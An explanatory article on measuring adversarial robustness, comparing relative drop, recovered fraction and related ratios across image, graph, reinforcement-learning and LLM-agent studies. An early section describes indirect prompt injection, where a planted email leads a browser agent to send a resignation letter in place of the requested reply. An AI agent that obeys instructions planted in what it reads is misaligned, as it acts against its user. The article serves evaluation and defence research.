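# Measuring adversarial robustness as the share of a performance drop that a training method recovers

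## Attacks, default and modified training, and the four scores

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps performing when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers measure it by comparing a model's score on a test with its score when an attacker tampers with the inputs. A model trained in the ordinary way often scores far worse under attack. Certain changes to the training procedure recover part of the drop, and researchers who propose such a change often summarize its effect in one figure, for example the share of the drop it recovers. A figure like this is calculated from four scores, and how an evaluator obtained them matters at least as much as the calculation.

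### Two kinds of attack

Much of the early work was on image classifiers. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a vision model to misclassify them. In other cases, a model classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Most laboratory attacks instead change the pixel values of a digital picture, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. People still recognise the object in the altered picture, called an *adversarial example*, but the model misclassifies it.

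Language models that read documents and act on them are open to a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in what the model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example involving an agent in a web browser, a model that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing this task, treats the instruction as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

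Researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. According to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it is possible because a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

In both examples, the model has already been trained and the attacker changes only its input. NIST classifies tampering with training data and extracting private information from a model as separate families of attack, and neither is discussed below.

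### The threat model: goal, knowledge, budget

A claim of robustness needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights or swap the picture for a different one, and no training method helps against that.

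An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A company that screens for malware cares much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Attacks on agents usually aim to make the agent take a specific action. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' test environments, a typical user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and a typical attacker plants text requesting the most expensive hotel in Paris.

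An attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to *black-box*, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

The *attack budget* is the limit on what the attacker may do. For images, it is normally a cap on how much each pixel may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust image models, sets the cap at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. This means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by at most 8. The benchmark uses caps small enough that the correct label should stay the same. With a cap of half the scale, the attacker could turn any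 picture into a plain grey square, and no model could do better than guess.

Text has no such obvious measure, so the budget for planted instructions mostly depends on where the attacker may write and how often. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) lets the attacker change only untrusted outside material, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker write once in each of a set of places inside the outputs of the agent's tools, but allows it to watch the agent's visible actions and revise later attempts.

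These details affect the results a great deal. Mishra and colleagues tested six snapshots of a model being trained to resist malicious follow-up messages. When they presented the same attack strings as retrieved documents instead, the attack's average success rate rose from 18% to 53%. Two attacked scores are therefore comparable only if the threat models also match in how the attack text is presented.

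### Training against an attacker

*Default training* is the ordinary procedure: show the model examples, compute a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse), and adjust the parameters to bring the average loss down. No step in it is meant to resist an attack. *Modified training* is the same procedure with such a step added. The best-known version is *adversarial training*, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as two nested problems:

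minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ that the budget permits. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

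Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it with a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the picture.
2. Work out, for every pixel, which direction raises the loss, and move the pixel a small fixed step that way.
3. Pull back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeat from step 2.
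4. Keep the correct label, treat the altered picture as the training example, and update the parameters as usual.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with steps of size 2 and a cap of 8. When they trained instead with a one-step attack, which takes less computation, the network overfitted to that attack at the larger budgets and showed no robustness against the iterated one.

Adversarial training for agents still has two parts, searching for an attack and updating the model, but the search now means writing text, and no formula gives the worst permitted paragraph. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. This attacker drafts an injection, tests it in a simulator of the agent's response, and revises it before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work. Zhang and colleagues train attacker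 and defender together, pit each against older versions of the other, and finish by training the defender to imitate demonstrations that were both safe and complete.

### The four scores

To measure what modified training achieved, an evaluator needs a model from each training procedure and has to score both models with and without the attacker. C is a clean score, A is an attacked score, and the subscripts d and m mark the default and modified models. The invented values below are the running example.

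| | No attacker | Under the stated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Default training | C_d = 90 | A_d = 30 |
| Modified training | C_m = 84 | A_m = 66 |

For image classifiers, C is the percentage of test pictures that the model labels correctly. To measure A, the evaluator runs the attack on the test pictures separately for each model and calculates the percentage that the model still labels correctly. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. With default training, its accuracy was 99.2% on clean pictures and 6.4% under the one-step attack. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean pictures and 95.6% under the same attack.

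Testing agents takes more setup. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks, each with a small program that checks the agent's output and the state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account to see whether the agent did the task. They avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The clean score, which they call benign utility, is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent solves without an attacker. To get the attacked score, they pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which makes 629 cases, and count those in which the agent solves the task without harmful side effects. Banking supplies about 16% of the tasks but 23% of the attacked cases, so a small part of the gap between the two scores can come from the different mix of tasks.

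An agent under attack can complete its task and still cause harm, for example by booking the right hotel but leaking the user's password. An attacked score can therefore count all completed tasks or only those completed without harmful side effects. The second score, safe completion, is better for most purposes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the default model completed 77.92% of tasks with no attacker and 61.08% under attack, but it both completed the task and resisted the attacker in only 39.60% of cases. Its loss is therefore about 17 points if all completions count and 38 if only safe ones do. After modified training, the two attacked scores were nearly the same (76.47% and 76.24%, with a clean score of 80.47%) because the attacker almost never succeeded. Readers should check which attacked score a paper uses before calculating the share of the drop recovered.

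### Attacked scores are upper bounds

A defender wants to know the model's *robust accuracy*, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test items on which the model is right for every change the budget permits. Computing it exactly is intractable in general. An attack can show that the model fails on an item, but if it finds no input that breaks the model, a better attack still might. A_d and A_m can therefore overestimate the score under the worst permitted attack on those items, but they can't underestimate it.

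Accuracy measured under an attack can be well above the true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of the iterated attack and 45.8% under twenty, all with the same perturbation cap of 8. When Croce and colleagues restarted one component of their standard battery of attacks thirty times instead of once, the score of one model on their list fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is often far below the true value, so Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking.

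In the running example, 30 and 66 are therefore upper bounds, and they may exceed the true scores by different amounts. The modified model's score is more likely to be too high because its training has prepared it for particular attacks. This is why evaluators ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the modified model itself. An easy improvement is to run several attacks and count an item as lost if any one of them succeeds, as Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes do.

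### All items, or only those the model had right

The four scores are percentages of all test items. Many papers also report a figure for only the items that the model answered correctly before the attack, and the vocabulary is treacherous. In the HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image models, "robust" performance covers all samples and "adversarial" performance only those the model had right. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use "adversarial accuracy" for the figure over all items. They restrict the *attack success rate* to the initially correct ones, and the two are then linked by a simple identity:

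A = C × (1 − attack success rate)

In the running example, out of every 100 items, the default model answers 90 correctly and keeps 30 of those under attack (33%), while the modified model answers 84 correctly and keeps 66 (79%). Over all items, the attacked scores are 30% and 66%. Both descriptions are correct, but the conditional figures, 33% and 79%, are calculated over different items for each model, and the modified model's 84 need not all be among the default model's 90.

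The identity holds because the attack in that paper skips items the model already gets wrong, so they stay wrong. The identity can fail when an attack plants text. Mishra and colleagues have the model answer, show it the injected material, and let it answer again, which sometimes corrects a mistake. If an attack made 62 of the default model's 90 right answers wrong and 2 of its 10 wrong answers became right by chance, the attacked score would still be 30, but the conditional success rate would be 69% instead of 67%.

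For agents, "attack success rate" often has another meaning, the share of all attempts in which the attacker's goal was achieved, whether or not the agent completed the user's task. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 41.31% for their default model. The agent completed the task safely in 39.60% of cases, and in the remaining 19% or so it resisted the attacker but still failed the task. Because of these remaining cases, subtracting this kind of success rate from 100 does not give A.

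### Three questions for four numbers

A model's fragility is measured by how many points it loses under attack. In the running example, the default model loses 60 points and the modified one loses 18. The effect of the training is measured by comparing the two models under the same conditions. It raised the attacked score by 36 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6 points.

One ratio cannot provide all three answers, because very different sets of four scores can produce the same value. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes failed to learn and assigned every picture to the same class. An attack does not lower the accuracy of such a network, but the network is useless as a classifier.

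Current work on agents includes less extreme cases. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against planted instructions, tests a detection filter on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter doesn't retrain the agent, but its effects can be scored the same way. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and 0.0% of the time with it. Clean performance, measured without attacks, fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent completed about two-fifths fewer tasks.

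## The relative drop: what share of its own score a model loses

A model's *absolute drop* is its clean score minus its attacked score, C − A, in points. The *relative drop* expresses the same loss as a share of the clean score:

relative drop = (C − A) / C

In the running example, the default model drops 60 points from a clean score of 90, a relative drop of 66.7%. The modified model drops 18 points from a clean score of 84, a relative drop of 21.4%. Some papers instead report the share of its clean score that a model keeps, A / C, which *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) calls "relative robustness". Both measures compare a model's score under attack with its own clean score, whereas the recovered fraction compares two models.

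### Why divide by the clean score

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on multiple-choice questions with an added hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. To explain why they use the relative drop, they imagine one model falling from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%. They argue that the same 5 points matter more for the weaker model, and that dividing by the starting score lets them average over benchmarks where the models' starting scores differ widely.

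Their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, illustrate this better than the invented example. The misleading hint lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 36% to 0% and that of the 70-billion version from 42% to 3%. The larger model lost more points (39 against 36), but only because the smaller one had already reached zero. The relative drop is 100% for the smaller model and 93% for the larger. An absolute drop in accuracy can't exceed the clean score, so a weak model will always have a small one, even if the attack makes it get every question wrong.

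*On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The attacker may add or remove up to 5% of the edges. On one dataset, the attack cut the accuracy of a model called GIN from 63.4% to 16.2% and that of another, AD-GCL, from 76.7% to 29.2%. Each lost about 47 points, which is roughly 75% of GIN's clean accuracy and 62% of AD-GCL's.

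Guerranti and colleagues also state that dividing by clean accuracy keeps the result between 0 and 1. The result cannot exceed 1, because accuracy cannot fall below zero, but it is negative whenever the model does better under attack. This happened when Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, attacked a defended model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy on one group of questions rose from 44.42% to 45.42%, a relative drop of −2.3%.

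To compare two models, Guerranti and colleagues subtract the reference model's relative drop from the modified model's and average the difference over datasets. In the running example this gives 21.4 − 66.7, or about −45 percentage points. A negative value means that the modified model loses a smaller share of its score and is more robust. Their formula is correct, but the sentence that accompanies it reverses the sign.

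### When the relative drop equals the attack success rate

The identity from the previous section, A = C × (1 − attack success rate), rearranges to

attack success rate = (C − A) / C

which is the relative drop. The two are then one number under two names, provided that the success rate covers only the items that the model had right at first. Several papers define it that way. *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks through the audio input of models that also take in images and text, leaves out items that were already wrong so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on fooling models that recognise targets in radar images, gives the same formula under the name "fooling rate".

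In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) study an attacker who alters the model's stored parameters instead of its inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. They calculate the rate on the items each defended model gets right so that they can compare defences with different clean accuracies, which is also the reason to use the relative drop.

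If an attack also repairs wrong answers, the two measures part, and the size of the gap is easy to work out. A model that has n items right at first, of which the attack breaks b while repairing r of the others, ends with n − b + r right, so

relative drop = (b − r) / n = attack success rate − r / n

The two measures agree only when r is zero. This is the case when the attack skips items that were already wrong. It is also the case under the definition of robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues use, because the attacker can leave an item unchanged within the budget, so any item the model gets wrong in its clean form counts as lost.

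r is usually small for a strong model, which has few wrong answers to repair, but it can dominate the result for a weak one. Suppose a disturbance makes a model guess at random among four options. Out of 100 items, a model that had 90 right keeps 22.5 of them on average and gains 2.5 of the other 10. A model that had 40 right keeps 10 and gains 15 of the other 60. Both end with 25 right. The attack success rate is 75% for both, which seems fair because the disturbance did the same thing to both, but the relative drops are 72.2% and 37.5%.

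One remedy is to report the two flows separately. Schild and de Melo (2026) do this in *Can't Find Waldo* for models that answer questions about images, though they study changes in image size, not attacks. Their first metric is a model's accuracy on the items it originally got right, averaged over the changes. Their second is the share of initially wrong items that a given change turns right. They recommend at least 75 items in each group, but a very accurate model may make too few mistakes on a small test to meet that minimum.

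Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use a looser definition of attack success in *RobustBlack*, counting every changed prediction, whether or not it was right before. They chose it to make the comparison independent of clean accuracy, and they note that it equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% clean accuracy. For other models, it can differ from both that figure and the relative drop. If the attack on the default model in the running example breaks 60 correct answers and changes 5 of the 10 wrong answers to other wrong answers, the attack success rate is 65%. The relative drop is still 66.7%, and one minus the attacked score is 70%.

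### Accuracy and error can rank two models in opposite orders

A model that is right 95% of the time has a 5% error rate, and an evaluator could equally well measure how much that error rate grows. The table compares the relative drop with the growth in error rate for two invented models and two of the models that Samsami and colleagues tested on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions.

| | Clean → attacked accuracy | Relative drop | Clean → attacked error | Growth in error |
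|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model P | 95 → 85.5 | 10% | 5 → 14.5 | 2.9-fold |
| Invented model Q | 60 → 51 | 15% | 40 → 49 | 1.2-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 → 79 | 19% | 3 → 21 | 7-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68 → 34 | 50% | 32 → 66 | 2.1-fold |

Relative drop ranks P as more robust than Q and Llama as more robust than Gemma. Growth in error reverses both rankings, because a high clean score makes the denominator of relative drop large and the denominator of growth in error small.

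The case for normalising does not settle which ratio to use. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) measures the effect of a mild image distortion by the relative difference in errors. It argues that a relative difference, unlike a plain one, does not depend on the model's base accuracy. Guerranti et al. and Samsami et al. give almost the same reason for dividing by accuracy. Both ratios still depend on base accuracy, but in opposite directions.

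Which measure an evaluator should prefer depends on whom the errors affect. If every wrong answer does equal harm, the absolute drop is enough. Over a million attacked queries, it translates directly into 95,000 extra mistakes for P and 90,000 for Q. Growth in error matters more to someone who has planned around a low failure rate, such as a team that checks every failure by hand and finds its workload almost tripled. The relative drop suits cases where what matters is how many successes survive the attack. In the running example, both ratios rank the models in the same order. Errors grow sevenfold for the default model and about twofold for the modified one. When the two ratios disagree, the choice of which one to report determines which model looks more robust.

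### Rewards have no natural zero

Accuracy has a real zero, at which the model gets nothing right. Many reinforcement learning agents have scores whose zero is set only by convention, and dividing by such a score can produce strange results.

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart. A robot earns 1 for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, for a maximum of 6 before time penalties. It loses 0.005 for every time step, up to 500 steps. The attacker is a simulated human who can only walk around where the robot observes it, and cannot touch the robot or cross the road between them. By loitering near the edge of the map, the human made some robots freeze, and mean returns fell by up to 126%.

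The relative drop can exceed 100% here because a robot that stands still for the whole episode earns −2.5. A robot that earns 5.5 without an attack and −2.5 under attack has a relative drop of 8/5.5, or 145%. If the designers had added 2.5 to every episode's total, the same robot would go from 8 to 0, a relative drop of 100%. If they had added 100, the relative drop would be less than 8%. Neither change affects which behaviour earns the most, so the robot's task is the same in all three versions.

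The choice of zero can also determine whether default or modified training looks better. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Qu and colleagues list a default agent that scores 21 without an attacker and −21 under attack. An agent with adversarial training scores 10.1 without an attacker and also −21 under attack. The absolute drops are 42 and 31.1 points, by which the modified agent does better. The shares kept are −100% and −207.9%, equivalent to relative drops of 200% and 307.9%, by which the default agent does better. Adding 21 to every score puts zero at the worst possible result, and both relative drops become 100%. This shift is sensible for a bounded score, because the relative drop then measures the share an agent loses of its score above the worst outcome.

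Even where rewards stay positive, the share of reward kept should be read alongside the raw scores. On the game Road Runner, the method that Qu and colleagues propose ranks first by this measure, keeping 109.7% of its reward, because its average reward happened to be higher under attack (32,076) than without it (29,252). The runner-up kept 100.2% but earned 44,732 under the same attack, so someone who needs an agent to play well under attack would choose the runner-up.

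### Chance level is a floor for noise, not for an attacker

Multiple-choice tests have a second candidate for zero, the score that guessing would earn. If noise destroys all the information in a four-option question, accuracy should settle near 25%, and it makes sense to measure the loss against what the model had above that level:

chance-corrected drop = (C − A) / (C − chance)

The two guessing models described earlier, which fell from 90 and 40 to 25, both get 100% on this measure, as they should.

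An attack that steers a model towards one particular wrong answer can push its score below the 25% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that fell from 36% to 0% on GPQA had only 11 points above chance to lose and lost 36, so its chance-corrected drop is 327%. Gemma 2 2B also fell to 0%, but it started at 24%, just under chance, so the denominator is negative and the corrected figure is meaningless. Its ordinary relative drop is 100%, but its clean score gave no sign that it knew any of the answers, so the hint only removed lucky guesses. For attacks that plant wrong answers, the evaluator should use zero as the floor and leave out models that start near chance.

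Chance may not even be the right floor for noise. Samsami and colleagues also removed the question from each prompt but kept the answer options. On SciQ, the smaller Llama model still scored 81%, slightly more than the 79% it scored with the question and a misleading hint. To find how much of a clean score depends on the attacked part of the input, an evaluator should therefore measure the floor by removing that part.

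Banerjee and Saifuddin did this with MedXpertQA, a medical question test that pairs images with long written case notes. The models scored almost as well without the images, so an attack on the images could be expected to have little effect. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 21.00% to 20.65%. This relative drop of under 2% is not evidence of robustness, because the model barely uses the images.

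### Whose clean score is in the denominator?

Banerjee and Saifuddin mainly studied whether attacks on images do more damage to answers about how objects relate ("Is the biscuit to the left of a banana?") than to answers about single objects. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, using ten steps of projected gradient descent, and tested LLaVA-1.5 and three versions of it that other researchers' methods had made more robust (SLADE, TeCoA and FARE). To compare these defences, they defined a *normalised residual gap*. They describe it as the "fraction of each model's clean performance that remains unrecovered under attack", which is a description of the relative drop.

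The published numbers measure every model's drop from the clean accuracy of the undefended LLaVA-1.5, not from the model's own clean accuracy. In the formula, only the attacked accuracy has a label for the defence, and the published results can be reproduced only by using the undefended model's clean accuracy for every model. In the notation used here, the gap is (C_d − A_m) / C_d, not (C_m − A_m) / C_m. The table recalculates the gap for all questions in GQA, the study's main test set.

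| | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Published gap | Relative drop from own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, undefended | 63.05 | 42.78 | not given | 32.1% |
| SLADE | 63.08 | 53.87 | 14.56% | 14.6% |
| FARE | 55.97 | 53.69 | 14.85% | 4.1% |
| TeCoA | 52.13 | 50.73 | 19.54% | 2.7% |

The order reverses. SLADE has the smallest published gap and the largest relative drop of the three defences, and TeCoA has the largest gap and the smallest drop. To see why, split the numerator into two parts:

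C_d − A_m = (C_d − C_m) + (C_m − A_m)

Of TeCoA's 12.32-point gap, 10.92 points come from the defence itself, before any attack, and 1.40 come from the attack. For SLADE, practically the whole gap comes from the attack. The published gap is a legitimate measure of how far a defended model under attack falls short of an undefended model that is not attacked. But because C_d is the same for every defence, the gap ranks defences exactly as their attacked accuracies do. It does not correct for their different clean accuracies, although that was its stated purpose.

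The choice of denominator also affects the study's conclusion about relations. Banerjee and Saifuddin subtract the gap for object questions from the gap for relation questions and get 5.3 percentage points for SLADE, 7.2 for TeCoA and 6.3 for FARE. Dividing by each model's own clean scores instead gives differences of 5.5, 1.6 and 2.4, compared with 19.1 for the undefended model. All three defended models still lose more on relation questions than on object questions, as the study concludes, but the defences have removed most of the difference.

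The choice of measure also affects how strongly the attack on the undefended model supports the main claim. Accuracy fell from 85.73% to 70.02% on object questions and from 57.33% to 35.90% on relation questions. Relation questions lost more in points (21.4 against 15.7) and in relative terms (37% against 18%), but errors grew 2.1-fold on object questions and only 1.5-fold on relation questions. Banerjee and Saifuddin repeated the test on 637 images that each had equal numbers of both kinds of question, and relation questions again lost more points (19.3 against 13.7). This rules out the possibility that relation questions lost more because they came with harder images. Starting accuracy still differed, at about 85% for object questions and 57% for relation questions, which is why the relative drop and the growth in errors rank the two kinds of question differently.

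## The recovered fraction: what share of the default model's loss is regained

The relative drop describes one model at a time. Someone who has changed a training procedure wants to compare two models and find out how much of the ordinary model's drop under attack the new procedure recovers.

To measure this, fix two reference scores. The default model under attack is what users have if nobody changes the training, so it gets the value 0. The default model with no attacker is what they would have if the attack did no harm, so it gets the value 1. Only one straight-line scale fits both points, and the modified model's attacked score has this position on it:

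R = (A_m − A_d) / (C_d − A_d)

The *recovered fraction*, R, is the share of the default model's performance drop that the training method recovers. In the running example, R = (66 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 36/60 = 60%. The modified model's clean score does not appear in the formula, so R would still be 60% if that score were 70 or 95 instead of 84.

R can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It is negative when the modified model does worse under attack than the default model does. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) interprets negative values of its version of the formula in the same way. R exceeds 1 when the modified model under attack beats the default model without an attacker, which can happen if the change also improves the system in general. R means little when the attack barely hurts the default model, because the denominator is then close to zero.

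Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, report both the relative drop and the recovered fraction. Their system retrieves sentences about a claim from a large collection and then labels the claim, on one dataset with six grades of truthfulness. The attacker adds sentences to the training evidence, written by a language model, that argue for a wrong label. This is a different type of attack from planting instructions, but the arithmetic is the same. In the worst case, the system's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses) fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%. They then added a filter that discards retrieved sentences that look out of place among the others, which recovered 73–80% of the loss on the same dataset. The filter is not a training method, but R can be calculated for any two systems.

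Even a recovery of 100% would only bring the F1 score back to about 0.28. R measures improvement as a share of the loss, so it doesn't show how good the system was to begin with.

### Three ratios that are easy to mistake for it

The same four scores yield at least three other percentages that a paper could describe as an improvement in robustness.

| | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered fraction | (A_m − A_d) / (C_d − A_d) | 36/60 = 60% |
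| Drop reduction | 1 − (C_m − A_m) / (C_d − A_d) | 1 − 18/60 = 70% |
| Relative gain | (A_m − A_d) / A_d | 36/30 = 120% |
| Recovery towards the modified model's own clean score | (A_m − A_d) / (C_m − A_d) | 36/54 = 67% |

*Drop reduction* compares the modified model's loss of 18 points with the default model's loss of 60, which gives 70%. This is higher than the R of 60% because the modified model starts 6 points lower, which makes its loss 6 points smaller for the same score under attack. Those 6 points, divided by 60, account for the 10-percentage-point difference.

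*Relative gain* doesn't account for clean scores. It has no upper limit, and the same improvement in percentage points produces a larger relative gain when the default model scores lower under attack. A model that goes from 1% to 3% under attack has a relative gain of 200%, whether its clean score is 5% or 95%.

The last ratio in the table has the same numerator as R but replaces the default model's clean score with the modified model's. In the running example this makes a difference of only 7 percentage points. It can make a much larger one, as the three defended image models that Banerjee and Saifuddin tested illustrate. Their accuracies in the previous section give these values:

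| | Recovered fraction | Relative gain | Drop reduction | Recovery towards own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLADE | 55% | 26% | 55% | 55% |
| FARE | 54% | 26% | 89% | 83% |
| TeCoA | 39% | 19% | 93% | 85% |

SLADE has nearly the same clean accuracy as the undefended model, so three of its four figures agree. TeCoA, which loses about 11 points of clean accuracy, comes last on the recovered fraction and relative gain, and first on the other two measures. An author could therefore present TeCoA as either the best or the worst defence by choosing the measure, while reporting every accuracy correctly.

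### Fixed and moving ceilings

The *ceiling* is the score that counts as full recovery. For R, it is the default model's clean score, which is the same for every method being compared. If each method's own clean score is used instead, the ceiling differs between methods. Papers often do not specify which ceiling they use, and one research group found that its own work had used the same name for both versions.

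Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied pipelines in which language-model agents solve arithmetic word problems in four stages. In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. They put a bogus calculation and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then measured what share of its fault-free accuracy the pipeline kept. The study involved no attacker, and it measured the share of accuracy kept rather than the share of a loss recovered. Both measures need a ceiling, which here is the fault-free accuracy.

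A pipeline built on the model Qwen3-14B kept 0.368 of its accuracy in one experiment and 0.221 in another, but most of this gap comes from using different denominators. The later stages never saw the original problem in the first experiment and received it with every word blanked out in the second, so in both they had only the faulty message to work from. The accuracies themselves were 20.8% and 19.2%, or 25 and 23 correct answers on the same 120 problems. The researchers divided 20.8 by 56.7, the fault-free accuracy when later stages never see the problem, and 19.2 by 86.7, the fault-free accuracy when every later stage can read it. Dividing both by 86.7 shrinks the gap from 0.147 to 0.019, and dividing both by 56.7 shrinks it to 0.029, so the mismatch in denominators accounts for 80–87% of the gap. The remaining difference is two problems out of 120, and when the researchers reran a set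 of these experiments, up to four answers per experiment changed by chance.

They wrote that "one metric name was carrying two quantities", so they gave the two ratios separate names and printed the accuracies next to them. The same study includes a more extreme case, in which an inspector agent checks the other agents' work. With an inspector that could read the original problem, the pipeline built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% despite the fault. That is 0.96 of the same pipeline's score without the fault (43.3%). It is also 6.25 times the fault-free score of a pipeline whose inspector could not read the problem (6.7%), because that inspector lowered accuracy even without the fault.

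The accuracies also show how the choice of ceiling affects a recovered fraction. In the next table, the strict pipeline is the default system, the pipeline in which all later stages can read the problem is the modified system, and the fault replaces the attack.

| | C_d | A_d | C_m | A_m | Recovered, fixed ceiling | Recovered, own ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 109% | 59% |
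| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 | 76% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 61% | 62% |

With moving ceilings, the change seems to help all three models about equally. With a fixed ceiling, it helps Qwen3-14B much more than Phi-4, and recovers 109% of what Qwen3-14B lost to the fault. Both readings are right. Showing the problem to every stage fixed a weakness that the Qwen3-14B pipeline had even without a fault, which raised its clean score by 30 points. The 109% is useful for deciding whether to install the change, because the modified pipeline with a fault beats the old one without a fault. But it doesn't reflect the 27 points that the modified pipeline still loses to the fault.

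The fixed ceiling is the safer default for comparing training methods, because with a moving ceiling a method can raise its recovered fraction by lowering its own clean score. If the modified model in the running example scored 70 on clean inputs instead of 84, and still scored 66 under attack, its recovery towards its own clean score would rise from 67% to 90%, even though the only change would be a worse clean score.

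### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The relative drop depends on where a score has its zero, which caused trouble with game scores and robot rewards. R does not have this problem. Suppose an evaluator replaces every score S by aS + b, where a is any number except zero and b is any constant. Then

R′ = [(aA_m + b) − (aA_d + b)] / [(aC_d + b) − (aA_d + b)] = a(A_m − A_d) / a(C_d − A_d) = R

The constant b cancels within each difference, and a cancels between numerator and denominator. For the relative drop, b survives in the denominator:

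relative drop′ = a(C − A) / (aC + b)

This equals (C − A) / C only if b is zero or the model loses nothing. Adding 100 to every score in the running example leaves R at (166 − 130) / (190 − 130) = 60% but lowers the default model's relative drop from 66.7% to 31.6%.

Error rate is 100 minus accuracy, so a = −1 and b = 100. Under attack, the default model's error rate rises from 10% to 70%, while the modified model's is 34%, so R is again (70 − 34) / (70 − 10) = 60%. R is therefore the same for accuracy and error rate, although switching between them could reverse a ranking by relative drop. Correcting for guessing also leaves R unchanged, as long as the same chance level is used for all the scores. In the Pong example, both agents scored −21 under attack, so R is zero wherever the scale begins.

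Drop reduction and recovery towards the model's own clean score are also ratios of differences, so they have the same value whether they are calculated from accuracy or from error. Relative gain depends on which one is used, since the same improvement is a 120% rise in accuracy and a 51% fall in errors.

The proof requires the same a and b for all scores. Dividing each model's scores by that model's own clean score breaks this condition. The default model's attacked score becomes 30/90 = 0.333, the modified model's becomes 66/84 = 0.786, and the ceiling becomes 1. The formula then gives 68%, which is the share by which the relative drop has shrunk, not R.

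### The answer still depends on the scale

Shifting and stretching are the only changes to which R is immune. Statisticians often convert a probability p into *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 59%. The scores in the running example become

- C_d: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
- A_d: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85
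- A_m: ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66

and R = (0.66 + 0.85) / (2.20 + 0.85), or about 50%. In terms of odds, the attack divided the default model's odds of a right answer by 21, and the modified training multiplied the attacked odds by about 4.5. It would take a second improvement of the same size to get back to roughly where the default model started.

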